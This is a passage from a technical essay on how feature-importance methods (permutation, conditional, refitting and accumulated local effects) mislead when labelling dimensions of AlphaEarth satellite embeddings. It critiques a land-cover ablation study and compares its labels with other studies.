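The documentation of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, shows the same problem in real data. A random forest classifies breast tumours as malignant or benign from 30 measurements of cell nuclei, and it is right about 97% of the time. Yet shuffling any single measurement never lowers its accuracy by much more than one percentage point. Some of the measurements must matter, but many, such as the radius, perimeter and area of a nucleus, nearly duplicate one another. The documentation then groups the measurements by rank correlation and keeps one from each group. A new forest trained on only those measurements is about as accurate as the first.

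### An input that cancels noise

A dimension can also score highly without any information about the target. Let s be the greenness of a field and d the haze in the satellite image, independent of each other and each with a variance of 1. Suppose that one dimension records greenness plus haze, x₁ = s + d, and another records only the haze, x₂ = d. The best probe for greenness subtracts the second from the first:

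$$\hat{y} = x_1 - x_2 = s$$

The weights are 1 and −1. Since x₁ has a variance of 2, it scores 4. x₂ scores 2, the same as a lone, perfect copy of the target would, although x₂ is uncorrelated with greenness. Stefan Haufe and colleagues used a similar example in 2014 to warn brain-imaging researchers against reading a linear model's weights as a map of where a signal comes from.

The high score reflects a real and unique contribution by x₂ to the probe, because without x₂ the best available prediction is half of x₁ and R² falls from 1 to 0.5. It would still be wrong to name x₂ "greenness". Rahman suggested that forests disagree with correlations because forests detect nonlinear relationships, but noise cancelling would produce the same kind of disagreement in an entirely linear probe.

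Gregorutti and colleagues describe a related case, in which two inputs have the same covariance with the target but tend to move in opposite directions. If each covariance is 0.3 and the inputs are uncorrelated, their formula gives each input a score of 0.18. If the inputs' correlation is −0.8, each scores 4.5. Most of the variation in the two inputs cancels when the probe adds them. The target depends on the small part that remains, so the probe needs large weights. Shuffling one input removes the cancellation. With a target variance of 1, a score of 4.5 means that the probe predicts far worse after the shuffle than if it had guessed the mean.

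### Combinations that never occur

Shuffling a column breaks its links with the other columns as well as with the target, which moves samples into regions with no training data. In a table that records sex and pregnancy, for example, shuffling the pregnancy column would produce pregnant men. The probe then has to extrapolate, so its loss depends partly on its predictions for impossible cases. A linear probe applies the same weights everywhere, but a forest or neural network can give erratic predictions in these regions.

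Shuffling one dimension of AlphaEarth's embeddings almost always produces a vector the model could not output, because its vectors have length 1. Replacing a value of 0.125 with 0.4, for example, makes the length about 1.07. The change in length is probably harmless to a random forest, which only compares single dimensions with thresholds. A more serious risk is that shuffling combines a desert-like value in one dimension with rainforest-like values in the rest.

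Hooker and Mentch show how a random forest makes errors in such cases. They generated 200 points with two inputs correlated at 0.9 and a target equal to the first input plus a little noise, so the second input has no effect of its own. Plotted against each other, the inputs form a narrow band along the diagonal. Shuffling the second input moves many points into the empty corners, where one input is high and the other is low.

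A leaf that covers an empty corner contains training points only from the band. In the corner where the first input is high and the second is low, trees that split on the first input use points where that input is high, so their predictions are sensible. Trees that split on the second input use points where both inputs are low, so their predictions are far too low. The forest's average in the corner therefore depends on the second input, which receives a positive score although it is irrelevant. When Hooker and Mentch trained neural networks on similar data, predictions in the corners varied widely between networks, which can also inflate the score.

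The size of the inflation depends heavily on the probe. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) predicted house values in the standard Boston Housing data (506 records, 13 inputs). One of their probes, a linear regression that included products of pairs of inputs, reached an R² of 0.92 on held-out data. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised its squared error by about 220, more than twice the variance of the house values. A restricted shuffle that kept the samples realistic raised it by about 0.72.

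Extrapolation had far less effect on a random forest trained on the same data. A forest averages training values, so its predictions stay within their range, whereas products of inputs can grow without limit. A forest's scores can still be wrong, but an error by a factor of 300 is unlikely.

### When scores shrink and when they swell

Several well-known simulations found that random forests score correlated inputs too high, whereas dilution suggests they should score too low. In *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) simulated a target from twelve inputs with variance 1. The first four correlated with one another at 0.9 and had weights of 5, 5, 2 and 0. Four independent inputs had weights of −5, −5, −2 and 0, and the other four had no effect. The sign of a weight shouldn't matter, so we might expect the first two sets of four to receive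 matching scores. Over 500 runs, the forests rated the correlated inputs much too highly, including the one with a weight of 0.

The correlated input with no weight has a covariance with the target of 0.9 × (5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8, because it is correlated with three inputs that affect the target. An independent input with a weight of −5 has a covariance of −5, which is smaller in magnitude. Each split in a tree considers one input at a time, so the useless input often looks better than the useful one, especially if the random subset of inputs available at that split leaves out those three inputs. Strobl and colleagues found that the inflation was greatest when the subsets were small.

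Hooker and Mentch used ten inputs with weights from 0 to 1.5. Five had a weight of 1, and two of these were correlated at 0.9. In 50 simulated datasets of 2,000 samples each, forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three inputs with the same weight, and often above an input with a weight of 1.2. Linear models ranked every input correctly. Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the test and again found inflated scores for the forest, but their neural network's scores stayed close to the correct ones. Their network explained about 99% of the variation in the target, and this very close fit may have made it behave less erratically.

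These results are consistent with those of Gregorutti and colleagues, because the simulations hold different things constant. Gregorutti and colleagues fix each input's covariance with the target. As the inputs become more alike, they share a limited amount of information about the target, so each gets a smaller weight and a lower score. Strobl and colleagues, like Hooker and Mentch, fix the weights. Two inputs with weights of 1 then contribute a combined variance of 2 to the target if they are independent and 3.8 if their correlation is 0.9. A linear probe still finds a weight of 1 for each, so their scores don't change, but a forest splits on the pair more often and then extrapolates, so their scores rise.

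An embedding is closer to the first situation. Rainfall varies by a fixed amount, and adding dimensions that track it doesn't make it vary more, so dilution is likely to be the more common problem with embeddings.

A forest can also assign high importance to a dimension that is merely correlated with a useful one, so neither a low nor a high score shows what the dimension contributes.

Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010) found in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* that forests gave correlated inputs a larger share of the importance when the inputs were related to the target, but not when no input was. They argue that whether these higher scores count as bias depends on the application. A geneticist looking for the region of the genome that contains a relevant variant may find it useful that the variant's neighbours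 score highly too, but someone trying to identify individual dimensions would not.

The bias towards inputs with more possible split points also affects permutation importance. In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) simulated 120 samples with five unrelated inputs. Only one input, which had two categories, affected the target. The others were continuous or had up to 20 categories. Over 1,000 runs, a standard forest's unscaled permutation importance ranked the relevant input first 93% of the time when its effect was strong, but only 19% of the time when it was weak, which is no better than picking at random. An alternative type of forest that doesn't favour inputs with many categories ranked it first 99% and 37% of the time, respectively. This bias matters little for embedding dimensions, but the advice to repeat the analysis with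 several random seeds before interpreting the scores applies equally to them.

### Shuffling among similar samples

Conditional importance avoids impossible combinations by shuffling a dimension only among samples that resemble one another in the other dimensions. The 2008 method of Strobl and colleagues works on each tree in turn:

1. Choose the inputs to hold steady, for example all those whose correlation with the input of interest is at least 0.2.
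2. Take the thresholds at which the tree splits those inputs, and use them to divide the samples into cells.
3. Shuffle the input of interest within each cell only.
4. Measure the loss of accuracy, and average it over all trees.

In their twelve-input simulation, this gave inputs with weights of ±5 almost equal scores, whether they were correlated or independent. Correlated inputs with small or zero weights still scored too high, but by much less than before.

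Borgonovo and colleagues instead convert every input to a normal distribution according to its ranks, predict the input of interest from all the others, and shuffle only the residuals, the part the prediction misses. The conversion keeps the new values within the range of the real ones. The method comes with a guarantee if a normal distribution describes the dependence among the converted inputs. For AlphaEarth, it would take 64 such predictions, which the analyst could reuse for every variable.

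For a linear probe, the conditional score is

$$\mathrm{CI} = 2\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x \mid \text{other inputs})$$

where the last term is the variance that remains in x once we know the other inputs. If x has an exact copy, nothing remains, and both copies score zero. If two inputs are correlated at 0.99, about 2% of the variance remains. In Hooker and Mentch's ten-input model, the true conditional score of each correlated input falls from 0.167 to 0.033 as the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, while its weight stays at 1.

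A score of zero therefore correctly measures a dimension's unique contribution but is badly misleading about what the dimension encodes. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, make the general point that conditional shuffling changes the interpretation of the score. An analyst who switches to it because ordinary permutation importance is "biased" is then measuring a different quantity.

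The method also has practical limits. When many inputs must be held steady, the cells have to be wide enough to contain several samples, and wide cells bring back some of the extrapolation. Different ways of restricting the shuffle can also disagree. In the Boston data, a second method that Borgonovo and colleagues tested, which generates artificial stand-ins for the real inputs, gave the zoning variable a score of 54 instead of 0.72.

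### Refitting without the dimension

Dropping a dimension and retraining the probe requires no artificial samples. For linear models, Hooker and Mentch show that the resulting rise in loss is about half the conditional score, so it also goes to zero when a dimension has an exact copy. In a forest that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from 14 inputs, they found that temperature ranked high by ordinary permutation importance but low when they shuffled it and then retrained. The data also include a "feels-like" temperature, which could easily take its place.

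Apart from computing time, the main difficulty is that when dimensions overlap, the differences in loss are small, so random variation between two training runs can hide them.

Averaging over several models reduces this problem, but it matters how one averages. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, compare two options: calculating an importance score for each model and averaging the scores, or averaging the models' predictions first and scoring the combined model. For importance by refitting, with squared error, they show that the second option multiplies the main part of the estimation error by

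$$r + \frac{1-r}{B}$$

where B is the number of models and r is the correlation between their outputs. Ten models with r = 0.5 would reduce that error to 55% of its size under the first option. In tests on three artificial functions with 20 inputs, scoring the combined model was consistently more accurate. For ordinary and conditional permutation importance, the theory predicts little difference between the options.

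Paillard and colleagues also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 people. The combined model reached an R² of 0.62, compared with an average of 0.54 for its ten members. It also identified two proteins with known links to insulin and body fat whose averaged scores were hard to distinguish from zero. Averaging makes the estimate of a dimension's unique contribution more reliable, but that contribution is still zero if the dimension has an exact copy.

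### Shuffling a group together

An analyst can test whether a set of dimensions matters jointly by shuffling them as a block, so that each sample receives all of the block's values from the same other sample. For a linear probe, the score is twice the variance of the block's total contribution to the prediction. Eight copies with weights of 1/8 together contribute exactly what one copy with a weight of 1 would, so the block scores 2 however many copies it holds.

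The table compares the scores in the examples above. In every row, the target has a variance of 1 and the probe predicts it perfectly. The last column gives the score from shuffling all of the probe's inputs together.

| Input | Correlation with target | Permutation | Conditional | Rise in loss after refitting | Whole group shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single copy | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
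| One of two copies | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| One of eight copies | 1 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Greenness plus haze | 0.71 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Haze alone | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

Only the correlation and the group score show that the eight copies carry the target, and only the correlation shows that the haze dimension doesn't. Hooker and Mentch note that the joint importance of two inputs can't be calculated from their separate scores. The most reliable check they know of is to remove pairs of inputs and refit the model.

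Choosing the groups is difficult because AlphaEarth's 64 dimensions form 2,016 pairs and far too many larger groups to test exhaustively. A group score also supports a label only for the group, which may be the correct result but doesn't provide the individual labels needed for a dictionary of single dimensions.

### Small steps instead of shuffles

Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, object that when two inputs with large weights are highly correlated, their conditional scores can fall below that of an independent input with a tiny weight. Hooker and Mentch accept this to avoid extrapolation, but Zhu and Apley consider the two problems equally serious.

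Their alternative sorts the samples by the input of interest and divides them into narrow intervals. Within each interval, it moves that input from the lower edge to the upper edge, holds the others fixed and records how much the prediction changes. Adding up these changes across the intervals gives a curve of how the prediction responds over the input's whole range, and the variance of that curve is the input's importance score. No sample moves far from its real position, so there is little extrapolation. The method also doesn't require retraining the probe.

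For a linear probe, this score is β²Var(x), half the ordinary permutation score. The method therefore protects against extrapolation but not against dilution, so one of eight copies would score only 0.016. The score measures how the fitted probe responds to an input, so it is arbitrary if the probe divides weight among the copies arbitrarily. Noise in a forest's predictions can also inflate some versions of the measure, and Zhu and Apley designed one version to reduce this inflation.

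Borgonovo and colleagues built two scores from accumulated local effects. In the ten-input test, one score's values and rankings were far from the true conditional values and rankings. The other gave the correlated pair the same importance as the independent inputs with equal weights. Borgonovo and colleagues consider this a failure to reflect the correlation, but it is correct by Zhu and Apley's standard.

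### A test for extrapolation

Before applying any of these remedies, an analyst may want to check whether extrapolation is a problem. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, propose a test for random forests. Before training, they add a column of random numbers as a baseline, since it is sure to be independent of everything else. After shuffling an input, they measure how far each altered sample lies from the training samples that share its leaves. If these distances are clearly larger than the distances after shuffling the random column, the forest is extrapolating.

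On simulated data with eight equally weighted inputs, two of them correlated, the test typically gave the correlated pair p-values between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median for each independent input was well above 0.5. In another simulation, a group of inputs correlated at only 0.25 showed little inflation and unremarkable p-values.

The test can identify unreliable scores but can't correct them. It also weakens as the number of inputs grows, because all distances become similar in a space with many dimensions. Foote and Krizanc saw this in simulations with 10 to 250 inputs and 50 to 150 samples. AlphaEarth's 64 dimensions fall within that input range, but satellite studies usually have far more samples. To address the problem, they combine the inputs into a few new ones before testing, which wouldn't help anyone who wants to label the original dimensions.

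### Redundancy that pairwise correlations miss

Dimensions can be completely redundant even when the correlation between every pair is low. Suppose that 63 dimensions are independent, each with a variance of 1, and that a 64th is their sum divided by √63. The 64th has a correlation of only 0.126 with each of the others, yet they determine it exactly. Any of the 63 can likewise be calculated from the other 62 and the 64th, so all 64 conditional scores are zero. At the threshold of 0.2 that Strobl and colleagues used, no dimensions would be held steady, and grouping the dimensions by correlation would leave them all separate.

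The variance inflation factor detects this kind of joint redundancy. For dimension j, it is

$$\mathrm{VIF}_j = \frac{1}{1-R_j^2}$$

where $R_j^2$ is the R² of a linear probe that predicts dimension j from all the other dimensions. A value of 1 means that the others offer no linear help, and 10 means that they account for 90% of the variation. In the example of the sum, it is infinite for all 64 dimensions. The name comes from regression, where the factor measures how much redundancy inflates the uncertainty of a weight. It also connects two of the scores above: for a linear probe whose inputs depend on one another linearly, the conditional score is the permutation score divided by the variance inflation factor. In the haze example, the factor is 2 for both dimensions, which turns permutation scores of 4 and 2 into conditional scores of 2 and 1.

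The factor is computed from the dimensions alone, without any external variable. If the other dimensions predict one dimension with an R² of 0.9, the remaining 10% of its variance might still carry unique information about rainfall, and only a conditional or refitted score would show it.

The variance inflation factor also misses nonlinear relations. Foote and Krizanc simulated two inputs, the sine and cosine of the same random angle. The two are uncorrelated, so with no other related inputs their variance inflation factor is 1. But their squares always add up to 1, so each determines the other except for its sign, and the forest's permutation scores for both were much higher than their conditional scores. The squares of the 64 values in an AlphaEarth vector also add up to 1. This probably has a much weaker effect on any one dimension in practice, since a probe would need precise values of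 the other 63 to exploit it. Training a forest to predict each dimension from the rest, and using its held-out R² alongside the linear R², would show how much nonlinear redundancy a forest probe can find.

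## Land-cover labels from importance rankings and ablation

Because dimensions can be redundant, an importance score is a poor basis for naming one. One response is to retrain the probe on only the highest-scoring dimensions and see how few are enough. In *What on Earth Is AlphaEarth?*, Benavides-Martínez, Arias and colleagues (2026) did this for land cover and found that two of AlphaEarth's 64 dimensions were enough to recognise water and 12 to recognise shrubland. They used these small subsets to label 43 dimensions and left the other 21 unlabelled.

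The retraining shows that a model can recognise a land-cover class from a few embedding dimensions. It doesn't show that those dimensions represent the class, because a different few might work just as well.

### From 130,000 experiments to a label

The classes come from WorldCover 2020, a European Space Agency map that assigns every 10-metre square of land to one of 11 classes. Benavides-Martínez and colleagues ran more than 130,000 experiments, each of which separates one class from all the others:

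1. Pick a continent at random, find a place there with the target class, and draw a rectangle of random size around it.
2. Sample pixels so that the target class and the rest are balanced. Use 75% for training and 25% for testing.
3. Train a model on all 64 dimensions. The model is a random forest or one of three kinds of gradient boosting, which builds trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones.
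4. Rank the dimensions by impurity importance.
5. Retrain on the top dimension alone, then on the top two, and so on up to the top 30.

They call the last step progressive ablation. For each class, they average the results over all runs and find the smallest number of dimensions that reaches 98% of the score with all 64. They then select that many dimensions, choosing those that ranked among the two most important in the most runs for that class.

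A dimension is a specialist if it appears in only one class's subset, a low-generalist if it appears in two, a mid-generalist if it appears in three, and a high-generalist if it appears in four or more.

| Class | Dimensions needed | Specialists among them |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 2 | A64 |
| Mangroves | 4 | A05, A27 |
| Built-up | 5 | A09, A35 |
| Snow and ice | 5 | none |
| Tree cover | 6 | A16, A23 |
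| Herbaceous wetland | 7 | A04, A11, A25, A29 |
| Cropland | 8 | A12, A50 |
| Bare or sparse vegetation | 10 | A63 |
| Grassland | 10 | A41 |
| Moss and lichen | 12 | A44, A57 |
| Shrubland | 12 | A18, A21, A26 |

The paper's list of subset sizes omits snow and ice, but its labels assign five dimensions to that class. The totals are 20 specialist and 23 shared dimensions, although the text describes specialists as predominant. The paper numbers the dimensions from A01 to A64, whereas Google's *Introduction to the Satellite Embedding Dataset* numbers the bands from A00 to A63, so A64 here is presumably Google's A63.

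Benavides-Martínez and colleagues argue that correlations with physical variables, such as Rahman's, don't necessarily capture how land divides into categories. They think it is more suitable to interpret a dimension by its role in telling classes apart, and they prefer to base the cutoff on classification performance rather than on an arbitrary importance score. Their method has three advantages. Trees can use U-shaped relations that rank correlation misses, retraining avoids the impossible combinations of values that shuffling creates, and the samples come from around the world instead of one country.

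They also note that importance depends on the learner and the data, that a different threshold would give different subsets, and that a dimension's role may change within a single region. They call the labels "approximations rather than fixed semantic labels" and have not checked them against physical measurements. Even so, they suggest that people monitoring cities prioritise A09 and A35, and that coastal managers focus on A05 and A27.

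### Most water runs did not need the water dimension

The subset sizes and the labels come from different calculations. In each run, the two-dimension model uses that run's top two dimensions. The label goes to the dimensions that ranked in the top two most often across all runs.

A64, the only water specialist, was in the top two in about 14% of water runs. That is well above the 3% expected if all dimensions were equally likely, so A64 has some connection with water. But the two-dimension model didn't use A64 in the other 86% of runs. The average over all runs was 98% of the full score, so even if every run with A64 matched the full model, the runs without it must have averaged about 97.7%.

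Many different pairs of dimensions are therefore enough to identify water. Each run covers a different place, so one pair may work best on Arctic lakes and another on tropical rivers. Alternatively, several pairs may work equally well everywhere, with chance determining which ranks first in a given run. The published averages can't distinguish between these explanations, but neither supports treating A64 as the dimension that encodes water in AlphaEarth.

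This also matters to anyone who keeps only the published subset to save computing time. Benavides-Martínez and colleagues report that small subsets cut classification time by 20% to 80%, but they do not report testing one fixed subset in every region. A user who keeps only A64 and A62, the other water dimension, therefore can't assume that the 98% figure will apply.

### Why so many subsets can work

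Several studies of AlphaEarth give reasons to expect interchangeable subsets. Van der Plas, Bakermans and Athanasiadis (2026), in *NeurEO*, examined embeddings of small squares of land across the United Kingdom and found clusters of strongly correlated dimensions. They also calculated the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions the data effectively use:

$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

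Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the i-th principal component. The principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. D would be 64 if the variance were equal in all 64 directions and 1 if it were all in one direction. For the British sites, D levelled off below 10. It was lower with fewer sites, so redundancy is probably greater within a single rectangle of the land-cover study than worldwide.

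*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025) estimates that AlphaEarth embeddings have an intrinsic dimension of 4 to 9. Roughly, this means that the vectors lie near a curved surface on which 4 to 9 numbers specify a position. There are about 27.5 billion ways to choose nine of the 64 dimensions, and in principle many of these sets would identify a position within a small patch of the surface equally well. Noise would make some sets much better than others, but a unique best set would be surprising.

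*From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* compares cultivated with uncultivated land in Maine. The average values for the two kinds of land differ by at least 0.8 standard deviations in 31 of the 64 dimensions. The cropland subset has only eight dimensions, so at least 23 of those 31 would have no cropland label despite their strong association with farming in Maine.

The Maine researchers also trained a linear classifier on the first two principal components, which they computed without land-cover labels. It was 90.2% accurate, compared with 92.3% for all 64 components. That is 97.7% of the full score, just short of the 98% threshold. Each component combines all 64 dimensions, so it would make little sense to name a single dimension based on this result.

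The researchers nevertheless conclude that discarding any dimension lowers accuracy, because accuracy fell slightly when they dropped the three least informative ones. It fell by 0.07 percentage points for a random forest and 0.15 for the linear classifier, or about 21 and 45 of the 30,000 test pixels. This is weak evidence that every dimension matters, though it fits their broader description of the signal as redundant but thinly spread.

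### What it means to be unlabelled

Benavides-Martínez and colleagues suggest that the 21 unlabelled dimensions may encode something other than land cover, such as atmospheric conditions, or signals too subtle for their experiments to detect. Some may also be unlabelled because they nearly duplicate labelled dimensions. Suppose that a and a′ are near-copies of one signal, b is a different signal, and recognising a class requires both signals. A random forest might assign 35% of the importance to each of a and a′, and 30% to b. The top two dimensions are then the two copies, so the model also needs b, and all three receive the label. A model that splits mostly on a, the slightly cleaner copy, might instead assign 65% to a, 30% to b and 5% to a′. The top two dimensions are then enough, and a′ goes unlabelled although it carries nearly the same information as a.

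So a subset chosen this way can be larger than necessary and can leave out dimensions that carry the information, and readers could not detect either problem from the final list.

The published importance frequencies also show how much the labels depend on the cutoff. A02 was in the top two in 10.9% of built-up runs but has no label, while A04 was in the top two in the same share of wetland runs and is labeled a wetland specialist. They differ because the built-up subset holds five dimensions and the wetland subset holds seven. A02 was also in the top two in 9.8% of water runs, so it seems premature to look for its meaning outside land cover.

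The categories have a similar problem. Benavides-Martínez and colleagues describe high-generalists as contributing little to any one class and interpret them as broad environmental gradients. But A03, a high-generalist, was in the top two in 15.8% of snow and ice runs, a larger share than A64 had in water runs.

Raising the threshold would enlarge the subsets, so some specialists would become generalists and some unlabelled dimensions would gain a label. The effect could be large because accuracy rises quickly over the first few dimensions and then flattens, after which a slightly higher threshold can require many more dimensions.

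The threshold is 98% because a further gain would be smaller than the uncertainty in the WorldCover map. That is a sensible cutoff for mapping, but the dimensions beyond it may still carry information about the class. The threshold also allows a large relative increase in errors. If all 64 dimensions gave 95% accuracy, the threshold would be 93.1%, so the error rate could rise by more than a third, from 5% to 6.9%.

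### Specialists that chance would produce

Benavides-Martínez and colleagues take the mixture of specialists and generalists as evidence that the embedding has a functional hierarchy. However, a mixture would appear even if each class had drawn its dimensions out of a hat. If class c draws $k_c$ of the 64 dimensions at random, the chance that a given dimension is in none of the 11 subsets is

$$\prod_{c=1}^{11}\left(1-\frac{k_c}{64}\right) \approx 0.26$$

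The same reasoning gives the expected number of dimensions in each category, using the subset sizes from the study.

| Category | Expected from random draws | Found in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled | 16.4 | 21 |
| Specialist (one class) | 24.1 | 20 |
| Low-generalist (two) | 15.7 | 11 |
| Mid-generalist (three) | 6.0 | 9 |
| High-generalist (four or more) | 1.8 | 3 |

Random draws would produce slightly more specialists than the study found. The study's subsets overlap somewhat more than random ones, but about one random draw in twenty would leave at least 21 dimensions unlabelled. The counts are therefore weak evidence of a hierarchy.

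Grassland and shrubland share six dimensions, whereas random subsets of the same sizes would share about two. The two classes look alike from above, so the overlap is probably real. The shared dimensions could be helping to separate low vegetation from everything else, in which case the overlap would reflect the classes themselves as much as AlphaEarth.

### Explanations written after the fact

Benavides-Martínez and colleagues give a physical reason why each specialist's class might have its own dimension. Mangroves, for example, combine dense evergreen canopy, brackish water and a coastal setting, while built-up land has artificial materials and strong radar reflections.

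These explanations plausibly describe the classes, but not the individual dimensions. The 20 specialists share ten explanations, one for each class that has any specialists. The four wetland specialists all have the same explanation, which doesn't distinguish A04 from A11. If the analysis had assigned A12 to built-up land and A09 to cropland, the explanations would fit equally well.

The explanations also seem to predict the wrong specialists. Snow and ice has none, although it should be a strong candidate if a distinctive appearance caused a class to get its own dimension. Shrubland, which is among the hardest classes to recognise, has three.

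To label a shared dimension, the researchers look first for a property that its classes have in common and, if they can't think of one, for places where the classes occur together. This procedure would rarely fail to produce a label. For example, A53 is in the subsets for mangroves and for moss and lichen, and they label it "Extreme conditions" because mangroves tolerate salt and lichens tolerate cold or drought. A blind test would be more convincing, in which the researchers write explanations for both real and randomly shuffled groups of classes, then ask ecologists to pick out the real ones.

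Each experiment is also normally limited to places where the target class exists. A mangrove run compares mangroves with whatever else is on the same warm coast. A27 may be good at separating mangroves from nearby forest and water, but it also has values across Siberia and the Sahara. An explanation of A27 should account for how it varies there too, which the mangrove runs can't test.

### Removing half of a text embedding at random

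An obvious check on a ranked subset is to compare it with random subsets of the same size. Benavides-Martínez and colleagues report no such comparison, but researchers have removed dimensions from text embeddings at random.

In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita et al. (2025) tested six text-embedding models with between 384 and 4,096 dimensions. They removed half of the dimensions at random, using ten different random selections. On 12 classification datasets, the models kept between 95.4% and 98.2% of their original scores on average. On retrieval, which means finding the documents relevant to a query, five models kept at least 94.6% and the sixth kept 87.3%. The results varied little between selections.

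By the 98% rule, a random half of the dimensions of E5-Mistral, the best-performing model, would be sufficient for classification. The other half is also random, so it would usually be sufficient too. Finding a sufficient subset therefore does not show that the remaining dimensions lack the information.

To find the cause, Takeshita and colleagues trained two models and measured the average correlation between dimensions at successive stages of training. This average did not explain how well a halved embedding performed. The dimensions could still be jointly redundant, which pairwise correlations can miss.

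Their explanation is that many dimensions make the results worse, so random removal discards harmful dimensions along with helpful ones. When they removed one dimension at a time from the E5-large model, the average classification score rose for 430 of the 1,024 dimensions. But each removal changed the score by less than 0.001, so some of these dimensions may appear harmful only by chance. The effect also depends on the task. For another model, MPNet, removing a single dimension improved average retrieval in 595 of 768 cases and average classification in only 246.

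Simple sampling could account for much of the result. These models typically measure the similarity of two texts by multiplying their values in each dimension and adding up the products. A random half of the products gives an estimate of the total, much as a poll estimates the views of a population. If the dimensions are independent and similar in size, and we keep m of D, the typical error in the similarity is about

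$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(1-\frac{m}{D}\right)}$$

This is 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1 for 512 of 1,024 dimensions, and 0.125 for 32 of 64. AlphaEarth may therefore not tolerate the random removal of dimensions as well as a text embedding sixteen times its size. A trained classifier can also adjust its weights to the dimensions that remain, so the formula applies more to similarity search than to land-cover mapping.

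### Sufficient for which task?

Other studies of text embeddings show that the number of dimensions needed depends heavily on the model and the task. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) found that gte-Qwen2 classified texts almost as well with its first eight dimensions as with all 3,584. E5-large, by contrast, lost about 13 points when cut from 1,024 dimensions to 128.

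Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026), in *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, compressed gte-Qwen2 embeddings further by projecting them onto a few directions and storing each number less precisely. At 0.01% of the original storage, or about 11 bits per text, the compressed embeddings kept 99.5% of the classification score but only 5.9% of the retrieval score. This may be because four of the five classification tasks are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. The answer is a single bit, so the classifier needs little of what the embedding contains. "Is this water?" is also a yes-or-no question, so a small subset of dimensions may be enough to answer it, however the other information is arranged.

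Matryoshka training scores a model on shortened versions of its embeddings, which encourages it to put the most useful information in the earliest dimensions. In *To MRL or not to MRL*, a follow-up to the random-removal study, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models that differed only in whether they used this method, then cut dimensions from the end. The ordinary models usually did better until about 80% of the dimensions were gone, after which the Matryoshka models did better. An embedding can therefore tolerate heavy cuts even if its dimensions have no special order, but the most severe cuts reveal an order if training created one.

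*Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026) includes the kind of control the land-cover study lacks. It compares the first k dimensions of three Matryoshka models with the last k and with k dimensions in shuffled order, by measuring how often neighbouring texts belong to the same category. The first k did better than both alternatives, and the advantage was largest when k was small.

A similar test for AlphaEarth would take little compute for water, which needs only two dimensions. An analyst could train a classifier on each of the 2,016 pairs, using the same regions for all of them, and test it on other regions. If A64 and A62 beat almost every other pair, that would show they are unusually useful for identifying water. The analyst could then look for the best pair among the other 62 dimensions. If that pair also reached 98%, A64 and A62 would still be convenient for mapping water, but there would be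 no reason to say that they encode water and the other pair does not.

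## Whether dimension labels hold in other places and studies

A label that describes a dimension itself should still hold when the place or method changes. This is easy to check with AlphaEarth because one network produced every vector, so A48 is calculated the same way in Morocco as in Kansas and only the landscape differs. So far, the labels from separate studies mostly disagree, although some of the disagreement may come from differences in the studies' research questions.

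### Lining up the numbers

Benavides-Martínez and colleagues appear to have numbered the dimensions from one in their land-cover study, so their A49 would be Google's A48. In case they didn't, the table also shows the results with dimensions matched by name. The US labels come from Rahman's dictionary and its follow-up.

| Google's number | US dictionary | Land-cover classes, if counted from one | Land-cover classes, if the names match |
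|---|---|---|---|
| A00 | Evapotranspiration | none (A01) | no such dimension |
| A14 | Night-time surface temperature | moss and lichen, snow and ice (A15) | cropland, grassland, wetland |
| A26 | Tree cover | mangroves (A27) | shrubland |
| A40 | Daytime surface temperature | grassland (A41) | grassland, shrubland |
| A48 | EVI (greenness) | none (A49) | none |
| A50 | Mean air temperature | cropland, shrubland, tree cover (A51) | cropland |
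| A56 | Leaf area | moss and lichen (A57) | built-up, moss and lichen, snow and ice |
| A57 | Annual precipitation | none (A58) | moss and lichen |

A48 is the dictionary's main vegetation dimension, but the land-cover study doesn't label it under either numbering. The study labels A26, the dictionary's tree-cover dimension, as a specialist in mangroves under the first numbering and in shrubland under the second. Mangroves are trees, so the first numbering partly agrees with the dictionary. But we would then expect the dimension to help with ordinary forest too, and the six dimensions that the study selected for tree cover include neither A26 nor A27.

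*Exploring AlphaEarth Embeddings* (2025), a blog post from the geospatial software company Element 84, links A26 to airports, which gives the dimension a third label. The post maps each dimension over Philadelphia, where dimension 26, counting from zero, stood out over the airport. It also stood out over the airports in Boston and Lisbon. This was an informal visual check in three cities. The result may fit the dictionary's label, "tree cover", since A26 rises as tree cover falls and an airport is a large treeless area, but a reader would not expect a map of airports from that label alone.

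If the land-cover study did number its dimensions from one, three of the dictionary's six strongest dimensions (A00, A48 and A57) have no land-cover label. Random labelling would leave two of the six unlabelled on average, and three or more about 30% of the time. So there is no sign that dimensions with a strong national correlation are more likely to have a land-cover label, though six dimensions are too few to rule out a modest link.

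A14 follows night-time temperature in the United States. Under the first numbering, it also helps to identify snow, ice and lichens, which are typical of cold places. Under the second, it helps to identify cropland, grassland and wetland, which a link between temperature and growing seasons would explain just as well. At most one numbering is right, so a plausible explanation for a match is poor evidence that the match is real.

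The two methods can also disagree without either being wrong. A48 could track greenness across a continent and still be unnecessary for separating grassland from the shrubland beside it, particularly if other dimensions carry the same information. A user would then need to know whether a label describes what the dimension tracks or what it is needed to distinguish.

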